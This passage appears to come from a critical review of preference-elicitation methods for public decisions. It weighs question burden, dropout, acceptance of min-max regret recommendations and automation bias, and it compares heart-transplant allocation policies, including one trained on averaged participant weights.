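Participants in the heart-transplant study answered an average of 39.8 questions (range 17 to 74) before the method had learned their weights, plus ten test questions. This is about four times the length of a typical survey, although the aim was to learn the weights themselves.

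People who gave up did so after 8.3 questions on average. Zilberstein and colleagues left them out of the analysis, so the accuracy figures describe only people patient enough to finish. Those who explained their answers were more predictable than the group as a whole, perhaps because they took more care. A method that needs 40 questions may work well for a committee willing to spend an afternoon on a decision, but badly for the general public.

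In the hospital study, look-ahead beat random questions with only ten questions, but it is unclear how good the recommended policies were. The Los Angeles simulations got a much stronger result with seven questions, but the simulated officials never made mistakes. Nobody has shown that seven to ten questions are enough to reliably identify a real person's best policy among 25.

The number of questions is also only a partial measure of effort. A comparison in the hospital study showed 28 figures, while one in the heart-transplant study showed six goals and a column with the difference on each. An analyst may get more careful answers by showing fewer attributes on the screen than by cutting a question or two.

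### Whether people accept the recommendation

A person can prefer a recommended option without accepting the rule that selected it. Participants in the hospital study saw only two policies, so their choices don't show whether they would have endorsed max-min utility. Even with the better questions, 39% of those with a preference chose the policy that was not recommended. Apartment hunters seemed to understand and accept min-max regret, but a poor choice of apartment affects mainly the person who makes it. Officials who must defend a decision to the public may want different reasons for it.

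In many procurement auctions, the buyer doesn't commit to a fixed formula and can decide which bids to accept after seeing them. Software that helps with the decision therefore has to learn how the buyer trades price against other features of the bids. Boutilier notes that such users, like the procurement clients mentioned earlier, are unwilling to "leave money on the table". These observations suggest that buyers want to know their max regret, but they don't show that choosing by min-max regret led to better purchases.

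High acceptance wouldn't prove that a recommendation is good either, because people may trust a computer's advice too readily. Johnston and colleagues warn of this tendency, called automation bias, and suggest using the recommended policy as a starting point that officials can refine.

Zilberstein and colleagues went further and used the answers to design a new policy. They averaged the participants' weights, which put 0.37 on years of life gained, 0.28 on survival while waiting and only 0.04 on distance. They then trained an allocation policy to maximise the resulting utility and simulated it on data from April to December 2019:

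| | Current policy | Most life-years first | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival while waiting | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
| Miles per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 |
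| Share of the best achievable utility | 66% | 92% | 95% |

The best achievable utility here is what a planner could reach by knowing in advance which hearts and patients would arrive. The new policy comes much closer to it than the current policy does, but most of the improvement doesn't depend on the participants' answers. It is better than the current policy on every goal except distance, so it would do better under any weights that don't weight distance heavily. A simple rule that gives each heart to the patient with the largest predicted gain in life-years also reaches 92% without using the learned weights.

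The answers matter more when choosing between that simple rule and the new policy. The simple rule is slightly better on life-years and the overall transplant rate, while the new policy is better for both disadvantaged groups and on distance. Participants disagreed about these trade-offs. For example, their weights on hard-to-match patients averaged 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.16. Some participants might therefore prefer the simple rule, but Zilberstein and colleagues did not ask them to choose between the two.
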